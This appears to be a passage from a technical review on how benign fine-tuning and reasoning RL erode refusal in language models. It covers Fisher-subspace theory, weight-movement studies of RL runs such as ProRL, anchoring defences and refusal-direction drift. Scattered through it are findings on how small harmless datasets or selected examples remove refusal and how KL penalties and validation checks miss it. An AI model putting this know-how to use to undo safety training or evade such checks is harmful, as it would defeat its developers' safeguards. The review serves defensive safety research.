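### Random updates as a baseline

In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Suppose a model has n weights and a safety subspace of d dimensions. If training moves the weights in a random direction, about d/n of the movement's squared length falls inside the subspace. With 8 billion weights and a 1,000-dimensional safety subspace, that is one part in 8 million.

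The expected safety loss is just as small. For a random unit vector g, the average of gᵀFg is the sum of F's eigenvalues divided by n, so a random step of length η causes an average safety loss of η²·Tr(F)/2n. If the leading eigenvalue is half of that sum, this average loss is one four-billionth of the loss from a step of the same length along the leading direction.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can destroy refusal, so real updates must be far from random with respect to the safety subspace. If they were random, the subspace would not need protection. Springer and colleagues try to explain how updates come to overlap with the subspace even when the first step does not.

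### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model θ*, and let P be the projection onto the safety subspace. Let B be the fine-tuning loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* The d leading eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to almost nothing.
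2. *Initial orthogonality.* The gradient has almost no component in the safety subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The vector Bg does have a component there: ‖F^½PBg‖ ≥ γ.

The third part is the new idea. Bg measures how the gradient changes direction as training follows it. The gradient can start with no safety component and still acquire one if moving along the task directions changes the slope of the training loss along the safety directions.

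To see how fast this happens, take gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, in which dθ/dt = −g(θ). Time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, d²θ/dt² = −B·dθ/dt = Bg, and a Taylor expansion around θ* gives

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·Bg + O(t³)

When the displacement is projected onto the safety subspace, the first term contributes at most εt, which is negligible if ε is small enough. The second term makes the displacement into the subspace grow as γt²/2. Safety loss is half the squared displacement, weighted by curvature, which gives γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues write the order of growth as λγ²t⁴. The extra λ is correct only if γ measures the acceleration as a plain length, but their formal definition of γ already includes the curvature.

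A small example shows where the fourth power comes from. Let u be a task weight and v a safety weight, both starting at zero, and let the safety loss be v². The training loss is −u + 0.02·u·v. Its slope along v is 0.02u, which is zero at the start, so training moves only u at first. As u grows, training also pushes v down. After training time t, u ≈ t and v ≈ −0.01t², so the safety loss is about 0.0001t⁴.

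The table compares the coupled case with an uncoupled one in which the training loss has a constant slope of 0.01 along v from the start. The last column adds a penalty of ½v² to the coupled training loss.

| Time t | Safety loss with constant overlap | Safety loss with coupling | Safety loss with coupling and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
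| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.14 |

With coupling, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, and ten times as much training multiplies it by 10,000. A developer who checks safety at t = 2 would see almost nothing wrong. Springer and colleagues say this is why safety failures look sudden.

### A gap in the proof

The last step of the proof does not work as written. The quadratic formula for safety loss has an error that can grow with the cube of the total displacement, which is mostly along the task gradient and grows in proportion to t. The lower bound on the loss is therefore γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³ for some constant C, which is negative for small t because the t³ term is larger. So the proof does not establish the law at the early times for which Springer and colleagues state it.

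The fourth power can be rescued in an ideal case, where the initial gradient has no first-order effect on any answer to a harmful prompt (gᵀFg = 0). A KL divergence is never negative, so if its quadratic term vanishes along a line, its cubic term must vanish too. Let s be the gradient of an answer's log-probability, as before, and K the matrix of its second derivatives. Along the curved path, the log-probability changes by about (t²/2)·(sᵀBg + gᵀKg), and the safety loss is

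L_safe ≈ (t⁴/8) · E[(sᵀBg + gᵀKg)²]

The first term in the bracket is the bending that Springer and colleagues describe, which is movement into the subspace. Their law omits the second term, which is change in the subspace itself. This term measures how the task direction g, which had no effect on refusal at the start, comes to affect it as the weights move along g. The two terms can reinforce each other or cancel, so γ alone does not give a lower bound on the damage.

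The earlier two-weight model shows the second term acting alone. Moving from (3, 1) by c times (3, −1) changes the refusal logit from 3 to 3 − 3c², and the safety loss starts out as roughly 0.2c⁴. This is also a fourth power, even though the path is straight and never enters the frozen subspace. We therefore could not tell from a fourth-power curve in a real model whether bending had caused it.

### What the theorem implies for an anchor

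Springer and colleagues attribute the failure of existing defences to rotation of the safety subspace during training, but their main theorem uses a fixed subspace, defined at θ*. An appendix allows rotation, provided that F changes smoothly and there is a clear gap between its d-th eigenvalue and the next one. Rotation reduces the guaranteed displacement from γt²/2 to (γ/2 − ρ)t², where ρ is larger the faster the subspace turns. (They state the requirement as γ > ρ, but this bound is positive only if γ > 2ρ.) The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the subspace turns quickly, which is the case of most concern to anyone relying on a fixed estimate of it.

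They conclude that projecting updates away from the safety subspace gives only temporary protection. That is true if the developer filters only the first gradient or selects the training data once at the start, but it does not follow for a constraint that acts at every step. If training follows dθ/dt = −(I − P)g, with P fixed at its original value, the displacement into the original subspace stays exactly zero however strongly the training loss curves. A penalty is weaker but still helps. In the example above, it cuts the safety loss at t = 20 from 16 to 0.14, while the task weight u still reaches about 20.

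A frozen anchor can therefore handle curvature coupling. Training can get around this constraint only if the subspace itself changes, which needs separate evidence. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) provides a little. It compares a network anchored with a full Fisher matrix, stored at the end of the first task, with one whose effective curvature partly adapts as the weights move. The loss on the first task rose by similar amounts in both, but the adaptive network kept more of its accuracy. The paper's tentative explanation is that the stored matrix fits the local geometry less and less well as training proceeds.

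### Experiments on rank and overlap

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their account. To test low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and compressed each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection. In every module, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of that concentration would appear in any estimate from only 100 examples.

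The second experiment asked whether overlap with the safety subspace predicts damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, then took each module's weight change ΔW and computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, in the compressed space. A Gemini model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With all weights trainable, the average ratings were:

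| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

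The overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice than for the ordinary datasets, but it did not identify the damaging Alpaca examples. It also did not track harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect this is because LoRA introduces new leading directions into the weight matrices.

The mathematics row is the closest to reasoning RL. Training Qwen on 100 grade-school problems raised its rating to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice, even though Springer and colleagues put the problems in the benign group with substantially lower overlap. The same problems did little harm on LLaMA, and none under LoRA (1.10, compared with 1.11 before training). These results show that supervised training on mathematics can damage refusal in some models, but not that rewarding correct answers does.

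The score has two further weaknesses. It grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a high score may mean that training moved the weights further rather than in a more dangerous direction. Dividing the score by the squared length of ΔW would separate the effect of distance from that of direction. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but they computed it from models they had already fine-tuned.

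Neither experiment tests the bending itself, because neither measures γ or plots safety loss against training time. The paper describes the second-order calculation as too computationally demanding, but the theorem requires only the single vector Bg, which can be estimated from two gradients computed at nearby points. That looks feasible for models of this size.

### Overlap from the first step

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a new task's updates overlap with the old task's sensitive directions immediately, without curvature having to bend training toward them. In small vision and text networks, nearly 10% of the new update's squared length lay in the most sensitive 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the random baseline. The overlap was present from the earliest steps, and it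 persisted even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text.

They trace the overlap to the weights learned on the first task. Training tends to give weight matrices a few strong directions and many weak ones. The old task's sensitivities and the new task's gradients both pass through these matrices during backpropagation, so they end up in the same small subspace. In their analysis of simplified linear networks, this effect is absent with one layer, appears with two and strengthens with depth.

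If the same holds for refusal in language models, the second part of the Alignment Instability Condition is false and the fourth-power law does not apply. Damage would begin at once and grow with the square of training time. Frozen anchors would benefit, at least early in training, because the damage would come through directions that the original estimate had already found. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for refusal. The networks were small, and their "old task" was an entire training run rather than a small amount of safety training added to a general model.

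### The Fisher ellipsoid

Other researchers treat a fixed Fisher matrix F as a reliable guide to which updates are safe. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, a talk at ICML's *Continual Adaptation at Scale* workshop, 2026) defines an update Δθ as safe if ½ΔθᵀFΔθ stays below a chosen budget. The safe updates form an ellipsoid around the aligned model, narrow along sensitive directions and long along insensitive ones. On an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the predicted loss of alignment matched the actual loss across 30 tasks with an R² of 0.991.

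This contradicts Springer and colleagues less directly than it might seem to. Both groups use the same quadratic formula for the damage at a given endpoint. The ellipsoid classifies endpoints, while the Alignment Instability Condition describes the path training takes to reach them. A run can bend until it leaves the ellipsoid, and the formula would still correctly classify its endpoint as outside.

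The R² is some evidence that a frozen estimate can remain accurate over ordinary fine-tuning. However, a few tasks with very large damage can produce a high R² even if the predictions for the other tasks are poor. A good fit over short updates is also weak evidence about thousands of training steps.

The ellipsoid is also least reliable along its longest axes. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a budget b allows a step of up to √(2b/λ). With a budget of 0.02 nats, the maximum step is 0.1 for an eigenvalue of 4 and 10 for an eigenvalue of 0.0004. If the eigenvalue is zero, as it is along (3, −1) in the two-weight model, the step can be any length. The move along (3, −1) therefore lies inside every such ellipsoid, even though it weakens refusal.

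Jung, Pandia and colleagues (*SAFE-DRIFT*, 2026) close this loophole by also limiting the total length R of the update. They select fine-tuning data so that the expected update stays within both limits, and they prove that the true divergence is then at most b + MR³/6, where M bounds the third derivatives. If the divergence is D, the average probability of a bad answer can rise by at most √(D/2), which is 10 percentage points when D is 0.02 nats.

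Because of the cubic term, a fixed estimate can become less accurate as training gets longer. Doubling the allowed length multiplies the possible error by eight, even if the budget b stays the same. When Jung and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 7 billion weights, predicted drift tracked actual drift closely for medical questions (rank correlation 0.967) and less closely for emotional-support dialogues (0.670).

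### Sensitivity after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured the safety Fisher matrix again after fine-tuning, which the theoretical papers did not do. Some of their results fit the Alignment Instability Condition. In the model before safety training, the five leading directions accounted for 66% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 52% for science questions. By a standard rule for counting significant eigenvalues, safety had a rank of about 8 and science questions about 11.

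The size of the eigenvalues fits the argument less well. Safety training made Guo and colleagues' model roughly a hundred times *flatter*, whereas Springer and colleagues describe the aligned model as sitting in a sharp region, where a small displacement does a lot of damage. The model probably became flatter because near-certain refusal keeps the Fisher matrix deceptively small, as in the two-weight model. With λ that small, the fourth-power law predicts slow damage unless γ is large. Yet refusal collapsed after just 25 updates (five passes through the 100 examples in batches of 20).

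The fourth-power law and the ellipsoid both treat λ as a constant, so the 11.2-fold rise in the last layer's leading eigenvalue is a further difficulty. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) explicitly assumes that the Fisher matrix keeps roughly the same overall size during fine-tuning, though its shape may change. For refusal, the size assumption failed in the last layer within 25 updates. By this measure, an anchor that uses importances computed on the aligned model would be about eleven times too weak in that layer.

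Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to initial orthogonality, training models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. A lightly safety-trained Llama model had an unsafe rate of 54.2% after training on these examples, compared with 83.0% after training on random ones. First-order overlap therefore seems to account for only part of the damage. The rest could come from bending, or from overlap that the selection missed, since it measured similarity to harmful gradients rather than overlap with the Fisher subspace. A second selection method gave mixed results, and for the most heavily safety-trained model the "low-conflict" examples did slightly more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%).

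Because a refusal signal survives in the activations, Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late computation that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with those of the aligned model restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This is weaker evidence for a late disruption than it seems, because the model computes its output directly from the final layer's activations, so swapping them would transfer most of the behaviour wherever the change had occurred.

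The recovery experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 benign examples. Without any further training, starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the heavily safety-trained model. Because refusal was so easy to restore, fine-tuning probably did not destroy much of what supports it.

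None of these runs tests the fourth-power law. In a Llama model that had learned refusal through DPO, the unsafe rate was 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000, so nearly all the damage had happened by the first measurement. A proper test would need checkpoints from the first 25 updates.

### From gradient flow to reasoning RL

The parts of the argument that concern only the aligned model carry over to reasoning RL unchanged. The random baseline, the low-rank structure and the quadratic cost of a small displacement do not depend on how training produced the displacement. (The Fisher matrix does have to cover the way the model will answer, including its reasoning if it thinks first.)

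The derivation of the t² term assumes gradient flow on a fixed loss. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that RL can have a fixed objective even though the model generates its own training data. When rewards are simply right or wrong, the average GRPO update is the gradient of a fixed function of the weights. For large groups of answers, that function is close to 2·arcsin(√p), averaged over the training questions, where p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly. The function has a gradient and a Hessian, so curvature coupling is just as possible in RL as in supervised training.

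The identity holds for a simplified form of GRPO with a fixed set of questions and fresh answers for every update. Clipping or reusing a batch for several updates breaks it. Resetting the KL penalty's reference model changes the objective partway through the run. Developers usually train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, so the path no longer follows −g and its acceleration is no longer Bg. These complications change the size of the coupling and could change its sign, but they give no reason to expect it to vanish.

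Initial orthogonality under supervised training doesn't guarantee the same under RL, because it depends on the particular gradient. The gradient from a reward for correct mathematics might overlap with the safety subspace more or less than the gradient from supervised examples does, and only measurements of RL's weight changes can show which.

The most serious limit is the time horizon. Springer and colleagues prove that their bound on the displacement holds up to some time t₀, but they give no value for t₀, and the expansion describes the beginning of a run. Fourth-power growth cannot continue for thousands of steps. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct produces no update, so the training signal fades as the model masters the questions. Jung and colleagues warn that their own local approximation might fail under RL, because the updates can grow large as the model moves away from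 its starting point.

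## Where the weights move during thousands of steps of reasoning RL

Whether a frozen estimate stays accurate over a long run depends partly on how far and in which directions the weights move. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements in *The Path Not Taken*, which compares released reasoning models with the checkpoints they were trained from. They find that reasoning RL hardly changes the strongest directions of each weight matrix. This doesn't establish that safety is preserved, because refusal may depend on other directions.

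Their longest case is ProRL ("prolonged RL"), a model with 1.5 billion weights that NVIDIA trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which already complied with most SORRY-Bench requests, so training could not reduce its refusals much. ProRL can therefore show how a long run moves the weights, but not how it affects an aligned model's safety.

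### Singular vectors and principal angles

Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input pattern v_i to one output pattern u_i with strength σ_i. The patterns are the singular vectors, and the strengths are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The terms with the largest singular values are the matrix's principal directions.

We can check whether training has rotated these directions by computing the principal angles between the space spanned by the leading k vectors before training and the space spanned by the leading k vectors after it. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If every angle is zero, the two spaces are the same. An angle of 90 degrees means that training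 has completely replaced at least one leading direction.

In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, these angles stayed small after RL and the singular values hardly changed. Supervised training rotated the leading spaces much more. One of their comparisons used supervised and RL versions of the same 14B model that had similar mathematics scores. In this case, at least, RL did not preserve the matrices simply by learning less, a possible explanation for the safety results of Cho and colleagues.

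### How many weights change

RL also leaves many individual weights exactly as they were:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised (produces DeepSeek's distilled model) | 2.8% |
| Distilled 1.5B | RL on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| Distilled 1.5B | RL on code (Archer-Code) | 52.5% |
| Distilled 1.5B | RL on code (DeepCoder) | 45.5% |
| Distilled 1.5B | RL on mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4% |
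| Distilled 1.5B | RL on mixed tasks (ProRL v2) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised on mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | RL on mathematics | 68.3% |

The two ProRL models have the fewest unchanged weights of the five RL models that share a starting point. This suggests that longer training changes more of the weights, although the runs also differed in their data and settings.

Many of the "unchanged" weights had probably moved by less than their storage format can record. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, which Zhu and colleagues used in their own runs, that takes roughly 60 updates in the same direction. A weight of 0.002 needs only about eight. When they raised the learning rate, most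 of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

They also checked whether different runs change the same weights, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights changed in both of two runs divided by the number changed in at least one. Across the five RL models trained from the distilled model, the overlap averaged about 0.58 in one middle layer, compared with about 0.43 if the runs had picked weights independently. If each run changes 60% of the weights, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance.

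The overlap is real but moderate, and part of it may have mundane causes. Small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily in every run, and the changed weights included more small ones than chance would predict. The runs may also have shared some training data. Zhu and colleagues describe the data of the five runs as disjoint, but according to *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's account of the training, ProRL took its 40,000 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset.

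The changes form bands of rows or columns within a matrix. Zhu and colleagues took snapshots of a run of their own after 240, 720 and 1,200 gradient updates. The bands were visible in the first snapshot and stayed in the same places as more weights changed. But each training step had four updates, so the last snapshot comes at step 300, and the stable pattern is evidence about a few hundred steps of RL rather than the thousands in ProRL.

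### Three proposed mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns with a "Three-Gate Theory". The first gate limits the size of each step, the second determines where the step goes, and the third is the rounding just described.

The first gate keeps each update close to the current model because RL reweights the model's own answers. Clipping keeps the steps small even without a KL penalty. If a step's divergence is at most K, and the Fisher matrix on the training questions has eigenvalues of at least μ in the directions of movement, then the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ).

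The limit applies to each step separately, so it does not keep the model near its starting point. In the quadratic approximation, divergence grows with the square of distance. If each of 3,000 steps has a divergence of one ten-millionth of a nat, the total is about 0.0003 nats when the steps point in unrelated directions and 0.9 nats when they all point the same way. In a run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues saw the divergence from the starting model rise steadily.

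In the second gate, the pretrained model's geometry steers these small steps away from principal directions, which the researchers expect to have high curvature, and into flatter ones. They did not measure curvature because doing so over long reasoning traces would take too much computation. Instead, they identified "principal weights" by rebuilding each matrix from its leading singular terms and selecting the largest entries. RL visibly changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict.

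Rounding could produce the same result, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight must move further before its stored value changes. The avoidance became stronger when the researchers excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, which would also be expected if rounding were the cause. Comparing movements in higher precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

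A second experiment has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues rotated the internal coordinates of some attention layers without changing the network's outputs, then repeated the RL training. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the entries changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. They take this as strong causal evidence that the model's geometry determines where updates occur. But rotating the coordinates also moves every change to different matrix entries, so the lists of changed entries would no longer match even if both runs had learned the same function. A fairer test would rotate the second run's update back before comparing the two.

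Their best evidence for steering comes from training only some of the weights. After 500 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.6% with all weights trainable, 56.9% with only the less principal half trainable and 55.4% with only the more principal half. Training the non-principal weights together with the small ones, 74% of the total, gave 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for a random selection of the same size. RL does seem to learn more easily through those weights, though the advantage is small. (The researchers call this selection the "safe mask", but the name has nothing to do with harmful requests.)

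### The singular values stay while the vectors change

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, distinguishes changing a matrix's strengths σ_i (its singular values) from rotating its input and output patterns. At the end of ProRL, the change in the singular values was about 0.01% of the size of the weight matrix and about 3% of the size of the whole update. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate that the matrices moved by about 0.3% of their own size in total.

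Deleting the refusal direction from a matrix with 1,536 rows would typically change it by about 2.6% of its size. ProRL's entire training run changed the weights by about an eighth of that. But a small change could still do a lot of damage if it followed the leading safety-critical directions.

These results are consistent with the small principal angles in the earlier paper, because the matrices moved very little and nearly all of that movement was rotation. *ISO* also shows that the rotation matters for reasoning. The trained model retained most of its gains when the researchers restored its original singular values but kept its new singular vectors. A 4B model trained with its singular values fixed throughout averaged 47.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the best ordinary run with the same underlying optimizer.

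The update seems to change both the input and output directions of the weight matrix. In a vision-language model that had gone through two stages of RL, a median of 1.8% of the update was left unexplained when the old singular values were held fixed and the input and output vectors could change. More than 40% was left unexplained when either the old input space or the old output space was held fixed, even with everything else free to change.

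However, *ISO* also weakens the idea that RL actively protects the singular values. A square matrix with 1,536 rows has about 2.4 million entries but only 1,536 singular values, so a small update in a random direction would put only about 2.6% of its length into changing them, close to the 3% seen in ProRL. After a correction for the shape of each matrix, RL put 1.02 to 1.35 times as much squared movement into the singular values as a random update would. For the supervised training that produced the distilled model, the figure was 89 to 1,364 times.

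So in this respect supervised training is the unusual case, and RL behaves much like a small random update. Some forms of steering are still possible, because an update can change the singular values at the same rate as a random update and still avoid the leading vectors. But stable singular values are poor evidence that RL avoids sensitive directions.

### How ProRL resets its reference model

ProRL used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001. *Scaling Up RL* describes the training as a sequence of eight runs. Near the end of the first, scores on programming problems fell sharply, so the developers performed a "hard reset", replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and clearing the optimizer's record of past gradients. Scores improved again in the next run, which kept the same settings. Later runs added instruction-following data, penalised answers that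 never ended, sampled more answers per question and allowed longer ones. The developers made two more hard resets when they increased the number of answers per question.

They reset the reference when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. The validation set covered mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and a logic puzzle, so a loss of refusal behavior would not have affected the decision to reset.

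After each reset, the penalty no longer counts the distance the model has already moved. Suppose training consists of five equal stretches in the same direction, with a reset between them, and the divergence from the current reference reaches 0.1 nats at the end of each. The penalized divergence never exceeds 0.1 nats. But in the quadratic approximation, divergence grows with the square of distance, so the divergence from the original model reaches 25 times that amount, or 2.5 nats. An output-based anchor with resets therefore limits how quickly the model changes, but not how far it moves from the aligned model.

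A parameter-space anchor avoids this problem as long as its centre stays at θ*, because it does not use the reference model.

### Forgetting under RL

Small weight changes do not imply that a model keeps its old abilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. For the 4B model, they compared the average accuracy on each task just after training on it with the average at the end of the whole sequence:

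| Training method | Just after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |

RL caused less forgetting than supervised training, but without a KL penalty performance still fell by 11 to 14 points. Abilities from before the sequence also declined, with the average on a separate set of benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 50.9% after GSPO.

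Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting because it measures divergence on the current task's questions, which is also why it fails to protect refusal. The argument is sound, but they overstate the experimental result, since the penalty reduced forgetting in both models. In the 4B model, it cut forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised final accuracy. The 2B model learned so much less with the penalty that its final accuracy was lower (42.3% compared with 44.3%).

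Their own method protects the weights that moved most while the model was learning earlier tasks. The idea is that movement can stand in for Fisher importance. In policy-gradient training, a weight's gradient is the advantage multiplied by the derivative of the answer's log-probability, and the Fisher entry F_k is the average square of that derivative. For plain gradient descent, Luo and colleagues show that

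expected squared movement of weight k = η²σ²·C_k·F_k

where η is the learning rate, σ² is the average squared advantage, and C_k is larger when the reward pushes the weight consistently in one direction. If C_k is similar for all weights, those that move most are also the most important.

This can be consistent with the claim that RL avoids high-curvature directions, because F_k here measures importance for the task that the model is learning, while principal weights are a stand-in for the curvature of the pretrained model. The formula breaks down under the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient and so cancels most of the effect of F_k. Under Adam, a large movement mainly indicates that a weight's gradients kept pointing in the same direction.

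Protecting the weights that had moved most raised the 4B model's final accuracy from 55.9% with GSPO alone to 67.3%, while protecting a random selection of the same size gave 56.2%. The form of the penalty mattered about as much. The 67.3% result used a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each movement, while a squared penalty on the same weights gave only 57.4%.

The difference is a reason to doubt EWC, which uses a squared penalty. The force of a squared penalty shrinks as a weight gets closer to its old value, so it barely restrains the many tiny movements that RL makes. An absolute penalty applies the same force at any distance. A higher coefficient might close the gap. Although none of the five tasks involved refusal, a squared penalty used to preserve safety could well need a much larger coefficient for RL than for supervised training.

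### Principal directions and safety-critical directions

RL could still affect refusal even though it avoids the principal directions of a weight matrix W. Those directions depend only on the numbers in W, whereas the safety-critical directions depend on how the model's answers to harmful prompts change when the weights change, and they can lie anywhere in the matrix.

For example, suppose a layer turns general language into fluent text with strength 10, detected harm into refusal with strength 1, and algebra into equations with strength 1. If the second and third output patterns rotate by 60 degrees in the plane they span, the singular values and the leading direction stay the same. But detected harm now contributes only half as much to refusal, and the rest of its effect goes into equations. For a harmful prompt with a refusal logit of 3, the logit drops to 1.5 and the refusal probability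 drops from 0.95 to 0.82. This rotation is much larger than anything measured in ProRL, but it shows that a model can lose refusal even when its singular values are stable and its principal angles are small.

Low curvature is no more reassuring, because curvature depends on the prompts. Suppose RL may change the model's answers to mathematics questions by at most 0.02 nats. The weights can then move by 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 4 on those questions, and by 1 along a direction with a curvature of 0.04. If both directions have a curvature of 1 on harmful prompts, the safety loss can reach 0.005 nats along the first direction and 0.5 nats, 100 times as much, along the second.

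Curvature on harmful prompts may not give much protection either, because it can be near zero along the directions that matter for refusal when the model is nearly certain to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues also examined Llama models trained on human preferences with DPO and a related method. They found the same pattern as in reasoning RL: stable singular values, small rotations and few visible changes to principal weights. These models were trained mainly to follow instructions, but developers also use DPO to teach refusal. If safety training follows the same pattern, it also mostly changes weights outside the principal ones, and later reasoning RL would make its changes in the same broad region. That would further weaken the argument that reasoning RL leaves safety training intact because it mostly avoids the principal weights.

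Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, come closer to linking the shape of RL updates with safety. They split each matrix's update ΔW, rather than the matrix itself, into singular terms. They kept only the largest term, scaled it up to the length of the full update and added it to the original model. Earlier work found that this preserves nearly all the gain in reasoning. But in four of the five models they tested, scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points. In the fifth, whose training included supervised stages, the score rose by 21 points.

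Ye and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the smaller terms of the update help maintain safety. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by 2.6 to 3.1 points in the same four models, so most of the drop in safety scores may reflect general damage. The largest term accounts for only a small part of the full update, so scaling it to the full update's length greatly exaggerates the movement in that direction. Correct answers to questions about safety also don't show that a model would refuse a harmful request.

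### Measuring the overlap directly

Zhu and colleagues did not compute a Fisher matrix or test their models on harmful prompts, so their results cannot show how far ProRL moved along safety-critical directions. They used a substitute for the matrix because it is hard to compute for long reasoning. It should be easier to compute for refusals, because refusals are short and Guo and colleagues needed only 100 examples per estimate. A model that reasons before refusing would take more computation.

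The comparison with random updates in *ISO* suggests a suitable measure. With F as the safety Fisher matrix of the aligned model, Δθ as the total movement during RL and n as the number of weights, it would be

overlap = (ΔθᵀFΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²) / (Tr(F) / n)

A random update scores 1 on average. A score well below 1 would mean that the RL update is much less aligned with the safety-critical directions than a random update, and a score far above 1 that it is much more aligned. Unlike the overlap score used by Springer and colleagues, this score does not grow with the distance the weights move.

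OLMo 3 would be a better test than ProRL, because its developers released the checkpoint from just before the RL stage, and that checkpoint already refuses most harmful requests. The overlap score would measure the weights' movement into the subspace, but to detect whether the subspace itself changes, researchers would also need the geometric test, with F recomputed on checkpoints from during and after RL.

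## How far the refusal direction moves during post-training

Researchers can estimate the refusal direction from only a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts, so it is much easier to track through training than a Fisher matrix. Two measurements of its movement seem to disagree. The direction drifted steadily while chat models were trained on worked solutions and ordinary dialogue, but it hardly changed between the later stages of OLMo 2's training. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether reasoning RL moves the direction, and they measure activations rather than the weights that an anchor constrains.

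### Drift during supervised fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 billion weights each and a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion. They used LoRA to train for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction in every layer from activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured its cosine with the original direction, which is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees.

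The refusal direction kept moving away from its starting point in all three models. It moved most in the first epoch and only slightly in the last five. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers in Qwen2, but it was strong near the output in every model. Du and colleagues publish the cosines only as plots, so the size of the drift is hard to compare with other measurements.

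Refusal weakened over the same period. Averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. This measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it may overstate the harm. But harmfulness ratings from a GPT-4o judge also changed a lot, with Llama 2's average rising from 1.20 to 3.33 on a scale of 1 to 5.

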